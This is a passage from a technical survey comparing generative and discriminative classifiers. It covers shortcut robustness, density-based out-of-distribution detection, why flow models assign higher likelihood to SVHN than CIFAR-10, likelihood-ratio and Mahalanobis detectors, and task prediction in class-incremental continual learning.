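Larger discriminative networks did no better on Waterbirds, so the diffusion model's greater size is probably not why it relies less on shortcuts. On CivilComments, an autoregressive network trained with the label after the text learned p(x) and p(y|x), and scored 91.7% on familiar data and 35.4% on the worst group. A network trained on p(y|x) alone scored almost the same, so learning about the inputs was not enough to prevent reliance on shortcuts. With the label before the text, the network learned p(x|y) and scored 79.8% and 61.4%. The label-first and label-last networks had the same architecture and number of parameters, so the difference of about 12 points on familiar data is an unusually clean measure of how much accuracy is lost by classifying generatively.

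### A simplified case

Li and colleagues compared LDA with logistic regression on artificial data to find out when each kind of classifier does better. The label y is −1 or +1. A core feature follows a Gaussian with mean y and standard deviation σ. A shortcut feature equals yB in 90% of examples and −yB in the rest, where B sets the feature's size. The remaining features, about a thousand, are noise.

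With σ = 0.15, the core feature alone separates the classes almost perfectly. LDA gave the shortcut almost no weight after as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression relied on the shortcut until it had thousands of examples. The two were about equally accurate on average, but LDA did much better on the minority of examples where the shortcut pointed to the wrong label. With σ = 0.6, logistic regression was better both on average and on the minority.

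The reversal can be calculated for unlimited data. When features are uncorrelated within each class, LDA weights each one by the difference between its class means divided by its variance. For the core feature, this is 2/σ². The shortcut has class means of ±0.8B and variance 0.36B², so its weight is 1.6B/0.36B² = 4.44/B, and it raises or lowers the score by 4.44 whatever the value of B. When σ = 0.15, the core feature's weight is 89, so the shortcut hardly matters. When σ = 0.6, the core feature's weight is only 5.6, and LDA classifies 63.1% of minority examples correctly.

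By Bayes' rule, the shortcut should add or subtract log 9 = 2.2 from the log-odds, because it is right nine times as often as it is wrong. LDA gives it twice that influence because it treats a feature with two possible values as Gaussian. Logistic regression can learn the correct weight, and would then correctly classify 84.3% of the minority and 97.5% of all examples, compared with 96.2% of all examples for LDA. The generative classifier's resistance to shortcuts therefore depends on having a more consistent feature to use. Without one, the error in its density model can make it rely too much on the shortcut.

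Li and colleagues also trained LDA and logistic regression on only 32 examples while varying the size of the shortcut and the amount of noise. LDA did better on both familiar and shifted data when the noise was strong, because logistic regression fitted the noise. Logistic regression did better on both when the noise was weak. Between these extremes, logistic regression usually did better on familiar data and LDA on shifted data, as on CelebA and CivilComments.

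### Why one autoregressive study found no such robustness

Chen, Inouye and Gao tested their classifiers on several altered versions of ImageNet and found them much less robust than diffusion classifiers. On sketches, the diffusion classifier scored 53.7% and ResNet-50 45.5%, but the autoregressive classifier scored only 34.0%. The autoregressive classifier beat ResNet-50 only on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they mislead ordinary classifiers. The researchers suggest that diffusion classifiers are robust because they learn to remove noise, not because of generative training in general.

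The results differ partly because one test involved a change from photographs to sketches, while the other involved misleading shortcuts in the training data, which Li and colleagues' autoregressive text model resisted. Fine-tuning also contributed to the difference. Chen, Inouye and Gao's classifier scored 40.4% on sketches with noisy averaging alone. Adding the contrast between right and wrong labels improved accuracy on ordinary photographs but reduced accuracy on sketches to 36.0%.

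Sudakov and colleagues' results suggest that token order is another cause. On sketches of all 1,000 classes, their smaller model scored 40.9% with 20 random token orders, against 30.1% for the row-by-row model and 36.1% for a diffusion classifier. Neither autoregressive model had learned to remove noise, so an autoregressive classifier can be robust without that ability. On ImageNet-A, however, even their larger model scored only 23.3%, against 34.5% for DINOv2.

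They also retested three of Li and colleagues' datasets with transformers trained from scratch. The columns alternate between results on familiar data and results on the worst group or shifted data.

| Classifier | Camelyon | New hospital | CelebA | Worst group | FMoW | Worst region, later period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discriminative | 95.4% | 53.8% | 93.9% | 35.9% | 30.4% | 14.0% |
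| Diffusion | 99.5% | 52.5% | 90.4% | 59.6% | 58.4% | 27.4% |
| Autoregressive, row by row | 99.6% | 50.1% | 89.3% | 59.4% | 34.6% | 18.9% |
| Autoregressive, random orders | 99.6% | 76.3% | 92.0% | 63.9% | 56.7% | 27.3% |

On CelebA, all three generative classifiers, including the one with a fixed order, did far better on the worst group. On Camelyon, the diffusion classifier had no advantage at the new hospital, although Li and colleagues found an advantage of more than 12 points with a different diffusion model. Resistance to a known kind of shortcut thus seems common among generative classifiers, while performance on images from a new source depends much more on the particular model.

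## Using density to detect inputs from no known class

Modelling the inputs often makes a classifier somewhat less accurate, but it also provides the input density p(x), which can in principle reveal inputs that belong to none of the known classes.

### What the density adds to the posterior

In the earlier example, class A has mean 0, class B has mean 4, and both have variance 1. An input at x = 20 is 16 standard deviations from the mean of B, yet the log-odds of B against A are 4 × 20 − 8 = 72, so the probability of B differs from 1 by only about e^−72. This happens because the posterior only compares the known classes with one another, and the input is far more likely under B than under A. The log-density log p(x), which takes both classes into account, is about −129.6 at x = 20, compared with −1.6 at x = 4, which shows that the input fits neither class.

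A classifier can have low confidence in its label for a familiar input. At x = 2, halfway between the means, the posterior is 50% for each class, but log p(x) is −2.9, which is not unusual for these classes. A detector that flags inputs with uncertain labels would therefore flag x = 2 and accept x = 20.

### Setting the threshold

The simplest detector flags an input when p(x) is below a threshold. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) describes one way to set the threshold, by computing the likelihoods of held-out familiar data and choosing the value that gives an acceptable rate of false alarms. In the example, a 5% rate puts the threshold on log p(x) at −2.96, and the detector accepts every input between −1.64 and 5.64. The same procedure works for any score, so *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (2025)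 can describe detectors in general by a score and a threshold.

The threshold fixes the share of familiar inputs the detector wrongly flags, but not the share of outliers it catches. If the outliers come from a new class with mean 8 and variance 1, the detector catches 99% of them. It catches 64% if the mean is 6, and only 0.03% if the mean is 2, which lies between the known classes.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that infinitely many regions contain 95% of the familiar inputs, and that choosing the one with the highest density is an assumption about what outliers look like. The assumption seems natural for two bell curves, and Yogatama and colleagues found that it held roughly for news articles from a missing class, but it can fail completely for photographs.

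### Higher likelihoods for unfamiliar images

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. They then measured the likelihood it assigned to images from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Glow used an average of 3.46 bits per colour value to encode new CIFAR-10 images but only 2.39 for the house numbers. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the house numbers took about 3,300 fewer bits per image, which means the model gave the outliers a higher likelihood.

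A VAE also gave the house numbers higher likelihoods, as did PixelCNN, an autoregressive model that predicts an image pixel by pixel. Models trained on Fashion-MNIST did the same for handwritten digits. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models didn't help. Stopping training early wouldn't have helped either, because the house numbers had the higher likelihood throughout training.

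The failure depends on the training dataset. The table shows the AUROCs that Kirichenko and colleagues measured for two flows, Glow and RealNVP, when they treated low-likelihood inputs as outliers.

| Familiar data | Outliers | RealNVP | Glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 6.0% | 5.5% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 56.0% | 52.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 10.8% | 13.3% |
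| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 99.99% | 99.96% |

An AUROC of 5.5% is much worse than guessing. Reversing the rule, so that high likelihoods count as suspicious, would raise it to 94.5%, but would also lower the 99.1% in the next row to 0.9%. A user who doesn't know what the outliers will look like can't tell which rule to use.

### Density and volume in many dimensions

Part of the explanation is that the inputs with the highest density need not be the ones a model usually produces. For example, a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value of a CIFAR-10 image, has a log-density at point x equal to a constant minus ‖x‖²/2. A typical sample has ‖x‖² close to 3,072, so its log-density is about 1,536 nats (units of the natural logarithm) lower than at the centre.

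Samples nevertheless almost never fall near the centre. Most lie about √3,072 ≈ 55 from it, and the chance that a sample lies within half that distance is below 10^−424. A ball of half the radius has 2^−3,072, or about 10^−925, of the full ball's volume, and the higher density inside it doesn't come close to making up for this. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a Gaussian centred on a plain grey image. That image has the highest density, but samples from the model never look like it.

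Outliers can have a higher density than familiar inputs without being at the exact centre. Suppose the outliers also follow a Gaussian around the centre, but with half the standard deviation in every dimension. Their average log-density under the original model is then higher than that of the model's own samples by ½ × (1 − ¼) × 3,072 = 1,152 nats. The log-density of the model's own samples has a standard deviation of only about 39 nats, so nearly every outlier has a higher density than nearly every familiar input, and the AUROC is close to zero.

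The house numbers in SVHN seem to resemble these outliers. Nalisnick and colleagues (2018) found that SVHN and CIFAR-10 have similar average images, but that the variance of SVHN's pixels is 11% to 21% lower, depending on the colour channel, so that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. They approximated the log-likelihood by a quadratic function around the common mean and showed that, for a restricted kind of flow, SVHN should score higher than CIFAR-10 whatever the model's parameters are. The approximation is crude, but it also correctly predicts that lowering an image's contrast raises its likelihood. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood.

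These findings don't mean that the density models are wrong. The CIFAR-10 model never generated anything like a house number, so it may give such images a high density but almost no total probability. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) likewise argues that a failed likelihood test doesn't show that the model is badly calibrated.

### What the flows learn about images

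The number of dimensions can't be the whole explanation. Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP on features from a network pretrained on ImageNet instead of on pixels. The AUROC rose from 6.0% to 73.3% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and from 56.0% to 99.99% for CIFAR-10 against CelebA, even though each image still had 1,792 features.

They trace the failure on pixels to the way these flows compute a likelihood. Each layer hides some pixels and predicts them from the rest, and accurate predictions give the image a high likelihood. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours in any kind of picture, so a flow can predict most of them without recognising what the picture shows. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow on clothes and tested it on handwritten digits, its layers predicted the digits' hidden pixels just as well. Images with large areas of one colour, such as house numbers,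 are especially easy to predict. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) also describes the problem as most severe when the new data is simpler than the training data.

Two further experiments support this explanation. Kirichenko and colleagues put a narrow layer into the networks that make the predictions, so that these networks could no longer just copy colours from nearby pixels. The flow trained on clothes then gave digits lower likelihoods than clothes, but the same change did not fully correct the ranking of SVHN against CelebA. The researchers also trained a flow to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 while lowering that of CelebA. This flow separated the two datasets clearly, which shows that it had enough capacity, but it still gave SVHN about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10.

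Ordinary maximum likelihood training does little to make a model learn such distinctions, because it evaluates the density only at the training examples. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density there is another with the same values on all the training examples and arbitrarily high values on any finite set of outliers. The two densities have the same training loss, so which one a model learns depends only on its design and training procedure.

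### Why a perfect density is not enough

Le Lan and Dinh argue that density thresholding would be unreliable even with unlimited data and a perfect model, because a density depends on how one chooses to describe the input. If an invertible function f converts x into a new description f(x), the density in one dimension becomes

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

Stretching a region lowers its density, and compressing it raises the density. In the two-Gaussian example, let f(x) be the share of familiar inputs below x. Its derivative is p(x), so the new density is 1 everywhere. The input at 4 moves to 0.75 and the input at 20 moves to just below 1. Both now have the same density, although no information has been lost. Other choices of f can give the outlier the higher density. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable function can produce almost any ranking of the inputs by density.

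Changing the description doesn't affect classification, because it divides p(x|A) and p(x|B) by the same |f′(x)|, which cancels in Bayes' rule. Likewise, an error that multiplies every class's density by the same factor changes p(x) but not the label. This helps to explain how van de Ven and colleagues' VAEs could classify CIFAR-10 images reasonably well even though VAEs trained on the same data give house numbers higher densities than CIFAR-10 images.

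Le Lan and Dinh also construct a picture in which most pixels are nearly black and a few are white. The white pixels all fall within a tiny range of colours, while the dark pixels spread over a range a thousand times as large, so both groups have the same density. A density threshold therefore can't separate the white pixels from the dark ones, even though the white ones look like the obvious outliers.

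These functions and pictures are deliberate constructions, and Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely choose a description of the data to mislead a detector. Their proof also covers only continuous inputs. Renaming discrete values doesn't change their probabilities, so the proof doesn't directly apply to PixelCNN, which models discrete pixel values and fails at detection anyway. The argument does establish that a low density has no fixed meaning without some justification for the description in which it is measured.

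### Dividing by a background density

One repair is to compare the density with that of a second model, which describes what all inputs of a similar kind have in common. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the score

log p(x) − log p₀(x)

where p₀ is the background model. Both densities change by the same factor under a new description of the input, so their ratio stays the same.

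Ren and colleagues treat an image as a background part and a meaningful part, and assume the two are independent. If both models describe the background equally well, its contribution cancels. They train p₀ on the familiar images after replacing randomly chosen pixels, usually 10% to 20% of them, with other values. This destroys most of the shapes but preserves general statistics such as the amount of black. In their model of Fashion-MNIST, the share of black pixels in an image had a correlation of 0.85 with the image's likelihood, which explains why digits on a mostly black background scored so highly.

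Suppose the main model gives a picture of a shirt a log-likelihood of −2,000 and the background model gives it −2,100, while a digit gets −1,300 from the main model and −1,290 from the background model. The shirt has the higher log-likelihood ratio, 100 against −10, even though the digit has the higher likelihood.

The ratio raised the AUROC from 9.5% to 93.0% with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN as the outliers. Ren and colleagues also tested it on bacterial DNA, in a setting that resembles continual learning. The ten familiar classes were bacteria discovered before 2011, and the outliers were 60 classes discovered after 2016. The following table compares the ratio with other scores, including the maximum softmax probability (the highest class probability from an ordinary discriminative network) and the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class in such a network's features.

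| Score | Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | Old bacteria against new |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 8.9% | 62.6% |
| Likelihood ratio | 99.4% | 75.5% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 73.4% | 63.4% |
| The same, average of 20 networks | 85.7% | 69.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 94.2% | 52.5% |
| Classifier for original against altered inputs | 45.5% | 63.5% |

The control in the last row is a classifier trained to distinguish the original inputs from the altered ones. By Bayes' rule, an ideal classifier of this kind would learn the same likelihood ratio, but this one did worse than guessing on the images. Ren and colleagues suggest that it learned features that reveal random alterations but not new classes. Here, at least, estimating two densities worked much better than training a classifier to learn their ratio.

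However, the ratio needs a good estimate of the background, and Ren and colleagues chose its settings using outliers that were not in the final test. For the bacteria, for example, they used classes discovered between 2011 and 2016. A learner that has never seen an outlier would have to use simulated ones. Detection also becomes harder when new classes closely resemble old ones. Among the bacteria, classes further from the known ones on the evolutionary tree were easier to detect.

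### Testing whether a likelihood is typical

Another repair follows from the Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions. If outliers can have densities that are too high, a detector should flag unusual values in both directions. In their 2019 paper, Nalisnick and colleagues average −log p(x) over a batch of M inputs and flag the batch if

|average of −log p(x) − H| > ε

where H is the average of −log p(x) over the training data. To set ε, they repeatedly draw batches of M familiar images from held-out data and choose a value that 99% of these batches stay below. In the Gaussian example, an input at the centre has a log-density 39 standard deviations above the average, so the test would easily catch it.

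Nalisnick and colleagues report the share of batches flagged instead of an AUROC. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of two-image SVHN batches and 100% of ten-image batches, with a false alarm rate of about 1%. An ordinary t-test on the likelihoods did about as well, so the improvement comes from averaging over the batch and flagging likelihoods that are too high as well as too low, not from how ε is set.

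Larger batches help because the average varies less, but a detector often has to evaluate inputs one at a time. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that it is usually unrealistic to assume a batch contains only familiar inputs or only outliers. The assumption is realistic when a continual learner receives a new task as a block of examples.

The test also fails when outliers have the same likelihoods as familiar data. Glow trained on CIFAR-10 flagged only about 20% of batches of CIFAR-100 images, even with 150 images in each batch. Both datasets consist of small photographs of everyday things, as old and new classes in continual learning often do. Glow trained on CelebA gave faces and CIFAR images almost identical likelihoods, so no threshold could have separated them.

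### Gaussians over learned features

A detector can model features that reflect what an image shows, instead of correcting the density of pixels. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) fit one Gaussian per class, with a shared covariance matrix, to the features of an ordinary discriminative network's last hidden layer. The score M of an input is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. Apart from a scaling factor and an additive constant, M is the highest class-conditional log-density. In the two-Gaussian example, M is 0 at x = 4 and −256 at x = 20.

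Streaming LDA already maintains these Gaussians, so a continual learner that uses LDA can get the outlier score with little extra computation. Lee and colleagues also extended their method to new classes, using a simplified update that gives each class equal weight in the shared covariance matrix. When half of the CIFAR-100 classes arrived after the network was trained, the Gaussian classifier did better than an output layer retrained with some stored images.

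Lee and colleagues justify using such Gaussians by noting that they lead to the same form of posterior as a softmax layer. But other densities can give that posterior too, so whether the features are close to Gaussian is an empirical question. In their experiments, the Gaussian classifier was about as accurate as the network's own output layer, which suggests that the approximation was good enough for classification.

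Two additions improve detection further. Before scoring an image, the method changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises M, which separates familiar images from outliers more clearly. It also combines the scores from several layers, with weights learned by logistic regression. The full detector is partly discriminative because the regression learns to separate familiar images from example outliers. In the main experiments, these examples were 1,000 images from the same dataset as the test outliers.

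When Lee and colleagues instead tuned the method on deliberately manipulated copies of familiar images, the AUROC with a ResNet fell from 99.1% to 95.5% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and from 98.4% to 84.4% for CIFAR-100 against SVHN. The CIFAR-100 result was still above the 79.5% for the maximum softmax probability. The following table compares results for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The flow results come from Kirichenko and colleagues, the PixelCNN++ results from Ren and colleagues, and the ResNet results from Lee and colleagues.

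| Score | Model | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Density of pixels | Glow | 5.5% |
| Density of pixels | PixelCNN++ | 9.5% |
| Likelihood ratio | Two PixelCNN++ models | 93.0% |
| Density of pretrained features | RealNVP | 73.3% |
| Maximum softmax probability | ResNet | 89.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer | ResNet | 93.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance, all additions, tuned without outliers | ResNet | 95.5% |
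| Mahalanobis distance, all additions, tuned on SVHN images | ResNet | 99.1% |

The studies used different networks and tuning, so small differences between their results mean little. On the same network, the plain Mahalanobis score beats the maximum softmax probability by 4 points, but the choice between pixels and features matters far more. The features in the last four rows come from a network trained to discriminate between classes, so this density model's success depends on discriminative training.

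### Scores from discriminative networks

The maximum softmax probability reaches 89.9% in that table without any model of the inputs. This is surprising because the input at 20 in the two-Gaussian example gets an extremely confident label. A likely reason is that unfamiliar images often activate a network's learned features only weakly, so no class gets a very high score, though training doesn't guarantee this.

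A common alternative is the energy score. *SABRE* (2026) describes it as replacing the maximum probability with log Σ_k exp(s_k), where s_k is the network's score for class k before the softmax. In a generative classifier with s_k = log p(x|k) + log p(k), the energy score equals log p(x). In a discriminative network it need not, because adding the same number to every s_k changes the energy score but leaves the probabilities and the training loss unchanged.

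For example, a logistic regression for A and B can use the scores 0 and 4x − 8. Its posterior is correct everywhere, but its log-sum is about 8 at the centre of class B (x = 4) and 72 at an outlier (x = 20), so the outlier looks more familiar. Whether the energy score works on real data therefore depends on what a particular network happens to learn beyond the posterior.

The best discriminative score can also change as a learner adds tasks. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* (2026) compares several scores on a dataset of 200 bird species. The table shows their AUROCs for an ordinary linear output layer. Entropy, −Σ p_k log p_k, measures how evenly the classifier spreads probability over the classes.

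| Score | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 79.3% | 77.4% | 79.6% |
| Entropy | 82.4% | 81.5% | 80.6% |
| Highest class score before softmax | 84.2% | 80.9% | 78.1% |
| Energy | 83.8% | 79.9% | 73.4% |

Scores based on the network's raw outputs perform best with five tasks but worse than others with twenty, possibly because the overall level of the raw outputs drifts as training continues. This drift directly affects the energy but cancels out in the probabilities.

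### What recent comparisons show

Recent benchmarks focus on scores that a user can add to a trained discriminative network. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) covers 40 detectors, including 30 of this kind and only one classed as density-based, a RealNVP flow. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) gives practical reasons for preferring such scores: they need no retraining or examples of outliers, and they don't reduce accuracy on familiar data.

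No score in this group performs best in every setting. Guglielmo and Masana (2026) report in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the leading methods edit the activations inside the network before computing a score, but that these methods' results vary between datasets and networks. They attribute this to differences in how the activations are distributed. Their method ranks the activations by size and replaces them with the values at the same ranks in a fixed profile taken from familiar data, which gives more consistent results.

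*MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the properties of materials, compares four families of detectors, plus classifiers trained on labelled outliers, in 264 settings. Scores based on distances in feature space, the family that includes the Mahalanobis distance, won 40% of the settings, more than any other group and twice the share expected by chance. But their average AUROC was only 55.3%, barely above the 50% of random guessing, even when the best distance method was chosen for each setting after the results were known.

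Similar difficulties occur with images. *BootOOD* (2025) notes that scores applied to trained networks often stop improving when the outliers resemble the known classes. To address this, the relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together, which makes it a likelihood ratio over features with that Gaussian as the background model. According to *SABRE*, this correction improves detection of outliers close to the known classes.

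### Whether detection requires a generative classifier

Few experiments vary only whether the model learns to describe its inputs. *Open Set Recognition Through Deep Neural Network Uncertainty* (Mundt, Pliushch and colleagues, 2019) comes close by comparing three networks with similar architectures: an ordinary discriminative classifier, a VAE encoder followed by a linear classifier on the latent variables z, and the same encoder and classifier with the VAE's decoder added. Mundt and colleagues call the third model generative because it learns p(x,y,z) = p(y|z) p(x|z) p(z), but it still chooses labels with a discriminative p(y|z), not by comparing class-conditional likelihoods.

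Mundt and colleagues computed the average hidden features of each class and measured how far the correctly classified training examples lay from that average. They fitted a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest 5% of these distances. The detectors flag an input if its distance is extreme under this distribution. None of them used a threshold on p(x). The table shows the share of outliers flagged when the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs.

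| Familiar data | Outliers | Ordinary classifier | With encoder | With encoder and decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 63.3% | 67.4% | 91.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 38.8% | 47.1% | 93.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | 30.7% | 32.1% | 88.8% |
| SVHN | MNIST | 23.5% | 24.9% | 70.7% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 83.0% | 88.7% | 95.1% |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 90.7% | 99.9% | 96.6% |
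| MNIST | SVHN | 85.6% | 97.7% | 96.3% |

Adding the decoder helped a lot when the familiar data were clothes or house numbers. When they were digits, the version without a decoder did slightly better on most outlier datasets. Averaging over 50 passes with random units switched off (Monte Carlo dropout) narrowed some of the gaps. For clothes against MNIST, it raised the version without a decoder from 67.4% to 95.2%, level with the generative model. For clothes against SVHN, the generative model still led by 94.5% to 58.7%.

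Mundt and colleagues conclude that detection might require generative models and call for larger tests, but their results on digits show that detection doesn't always require them. The detector uses only distances between hidden features, so the decoder's benefit doesn't come from comparing densities of whole images. More plausibly, the decoder helps because a network that must reconstruct an image keeps more of it, including details that distinguish a shoe from a house number. Masarczyk and colleagues' autoencoders also seem to have kept more of the image.

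## Novelty detection as part of learning new classes

A class-incremental learner faces a kind of outlier detection problem even when every input belongs to a class it has learned. If one task contains cats and dogs and the next contains rabbits and ducks, a picture of a rabbit is an outlier for the first task. A learner that could tell whether an input belongs to any given task would not suffer from task confusion.

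### Splitting the prediction in two

Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, work out this link. Each class belongs to exactly one task, so the probability of class j in task k is a product:

P(class j | x) = P(class j | x, task k) × P(task k | x)

The first factor is within-task prediction, and the second is task prediction. A learner that is given the task label needs only the first. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the cross-entropy loss on an example is the within-task loss plus the task-prediction loss.

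Suppose a learner picks the right class within the task for 95% of inputs and the right task for 70%. If the two kinds of error are independent, it classifies 0.95 × 0.70 = 66.5% of inputs correctly. If they are not, its accuracy can range from 65%, when the two errors never fall on the same input, to 70%, when every within-task error falls on an input whose task is also wrong. Perfect within-task prediction would raise accuracy only to 70%, while raising task prediction to 95% would raise it to about 90%.

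### What the theorem proves

Kim and colleagues then give each task its own detector, which outputs the probability that an input belongs to that task. They divide each output by the sum of all the outputs to get task probabilities, and prove that the task-prediction loss approaches zero as the detectors' losses do. Good detectors and good within-task prediction are therefore sufficient for good class-incremental learning.

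However, the detectors have to improve as tasks are added. Suppose the detector for the input's own task gives a probability of 0.95 and every other detector gives 0.05. With two tasks, the correct task has a probability of 0.95/(0.95 + 0.05) = 95%. With ten tasks, it has 0.95/(0.95 + 9 × 0.05) = 68%, and with twenty, only 50%.

Good detectors are also necessary, in the sense that a good class-incremental classifier can be used to build one for each task. Summing the classifier's probabilities for a task's classes gives a detector for that task, whose loss is never higher than the classifier's own. The theorem describes a finished model, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show how to train one. *Learnability and Algorithm for Continual Learning* (2023) later proves that class-incremental learning is possible, on the assumption that outlier detection is learnable.

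The 2022 theory assumes that no input can belong to two classes, which is false for the overlapping Gaussians in the earlier examples. More importantly, it counts only inputs from other learned tasks as outliers. *Open-World Continual Learning* (2023) calls this the closed-world case and deals separately with inputs from outside all the learned tasks. In the two-Gaussian example, with A as the first task and B as the second, the posterior probability of B separates the two tasks well, but it is also almost 100% for the outlier at x = 20. An accurate continual learner may therefore fail to detect a new class.

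### Testing the link

Kim and colleagues tested the theory with HAT, a method that gives each task its own outputs and uses masks to stop later tasks from changing the units important to earlier ones. HAT forgets very little but often assigns inputs to the wrong task. Kim and colleagues replaced its usual training on each task with CSI, an outlier detection method that uses rotated images as artificial outliers. The last two columns of the table show the accuracy over all classes divided by the accuracy within tasks. This is the share of inputs assigned to the right task, among those classified correctly within their task.

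| Data | Within task, HAT | Within task, with CSI | All classes, HAT | All classes, with CSI | Right task, HAT | Right task, with CSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | 96.7% | 98.7% | 62.7% | 87.8% | 65% | 89% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 84.0% | 92.0% | 41.1% | 63.3% | 49% | 69% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 85.0% | 94.3% | 25.6% | 54.6% | 30% | 58% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 10 tasks | 63.8% | 72.4% | 29.8% | 47.1% | 47% | 65% |

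Most of the improvement comes from task prediction. On CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, the average AUROC of the task detectors rose from 77.7% to 84.5%. But CSI also improved accuracy within tasks, so its effect was not limited to the detectors.

In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues applied another detection method, ODIN, to nine continual learners on CIFAR-100. ODIN rescales a network's outputs and slightly alters its inputs at test time, without changing the trained network. In eight of the learners, accuracy and AUROC moved in the same direction, though often by very little. In the ninth, LwF, AUROC fell from 88.3% to 87.1% while accuracy rose from 45.3% to 51.8%.

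LwF favours recent tasks, and Kim and colleagues suggest that ODIN's rescaling partly corrects this. A detector's AUROC can't measure this bias because it depends only on how one task's scores rank the inputs. Adding 10 to every score for one task would leave its AUROC unchanged but cause many more inputs to be assigned to that task. Task prediction therefore needs scores on a common scale as well as good rankings. Kim and colleagues used a few stored images to fit a scale and a shift for each task, which raised the accuracy of HAT with CSI from 63.3% to 65.2% with ten tasks and from 54.6% to 58.0% with twenty.

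### Comparing each task with the others

An ordinary outlier detector has no examples of what it must reject. A learner that only has to identify the task is better off, because the alternatives are the other tasks it has learned. Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction*, therefore score task t by the ratio

p_t(x) / p_other(x)

where p_t is the density of inputs from task t and p_other that of inputs from all the other learned tasks. By Bayes' rule, this ratio times the prior odds of the task gives its posterior odds. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics, says that no other test catches more inputs from other tasks at the same rate of false alarms.

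Their example resembles the case of house-number images, whose distribution lies inside that of CIFAR-10. Inputs from task t follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and inputs from the other tasks follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 0.01. The density of task t is higher at 0 than at 1. But the density of the other tasks is ten times that of task t at 0 and almost zero at 1, so an input at 1 is far more likely to come from task t than an input at 0 is.

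The method, TPL, replaces both densities with distances between features. It uses the Mahalanobis distance to the task's nearest class mean for p_t, and the distance to the nearest stored images from other tasks for p_other. It combines the resulting ratio with the network's highest class score for the task, then converts the results for all tasks into probabilities. The features come from a pretrained transformer with small trainable adapters, which HAT protects from later tasks. While learning each task, the network also trains on an extra class of stored images from earlier tasks.

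Lin and colleagues averaged final accuracy over five task sequences from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. HAT alone scored 63.4%. Adding the highest class score raised this to 68.7%, adding the likelihood ratio instead raised it to 71.3%, and adding both, as TPL does, raised it to 76.2%. ROW, an earlier method built on outlier detection, reached 73.7%, and joint training reached 81.3%. Halving the number of stored images lowered TPL's accuracy by less than a percentage point.

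TPL adds density-like scores to a discriminative network, which still chooses the class within each task. A generative classifier gets the task probabilities directly by adding up p(x|y) p(y) over the classes in each task, which requires no stored images. Streaming LDA, which works this way, scored 68.0% in the same comparison. However, it used frozen features without adapters, so the 8-point difference doesn't show which way of predicting the task is better.

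### From an unfamiliar input to a new class

When inputs can come from classes outside all the learned tasks, detection is the first step in a cycle of learning new classes. The learner scores each input and classifies it if the score passes a threshold. Otherwise it sets the input aside unlabeled. Once it has collected enough of these inputs, a person labels them. Some belong to old classes, and the rest become the examples of a new class. The learner then adds the new class, updates the class frequencies and resets the threshold.

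The labelling step is hard to skip, because the detector can flag more inputs from known classes than from new ones. In the earlier example, a threshold of −2.96 on log p(x) flags 5% of the inputs from A and B and 99% of those from a new class C with mean 8. If ten of every thousand inputs come from C, the detector flags about ten from C and about fifty from A and B.

The flagged inputs are also a biased sample of the new class. If the new class has a mean of 6 instead of 8, the detector flags only the 64% of its inputs above 5.64. These have a mean of 6.58 and a variance of 0.45, so a Gaussian fitted to them would be too narrow and too far from B. The learner therefore needs examples of the new class that the detector has not filtered.

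Experiments rarely cover the whole cycle of detecting new classes and then learning them. *Continual Novelty Detection* (2021) criticises earlier work on open-world systems for hardly testing whether they detect new classes. Its own experiments measure detection during continual learning, but the detector's output doesn't affect what the learner is trained on next.

### One model for classification, replay and rejection

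*Unified Probabilistic Deep Continual Learning through Generative Replay and Open Set Recognition* (Mundt, Majumder and colleagues, 2019) uses a single VAE to learn classes in sequence and reject unfamiliar inputs. A linear classifier predicts labels from the VAE's latent variables z, as in the network with a decoder in the previous section.

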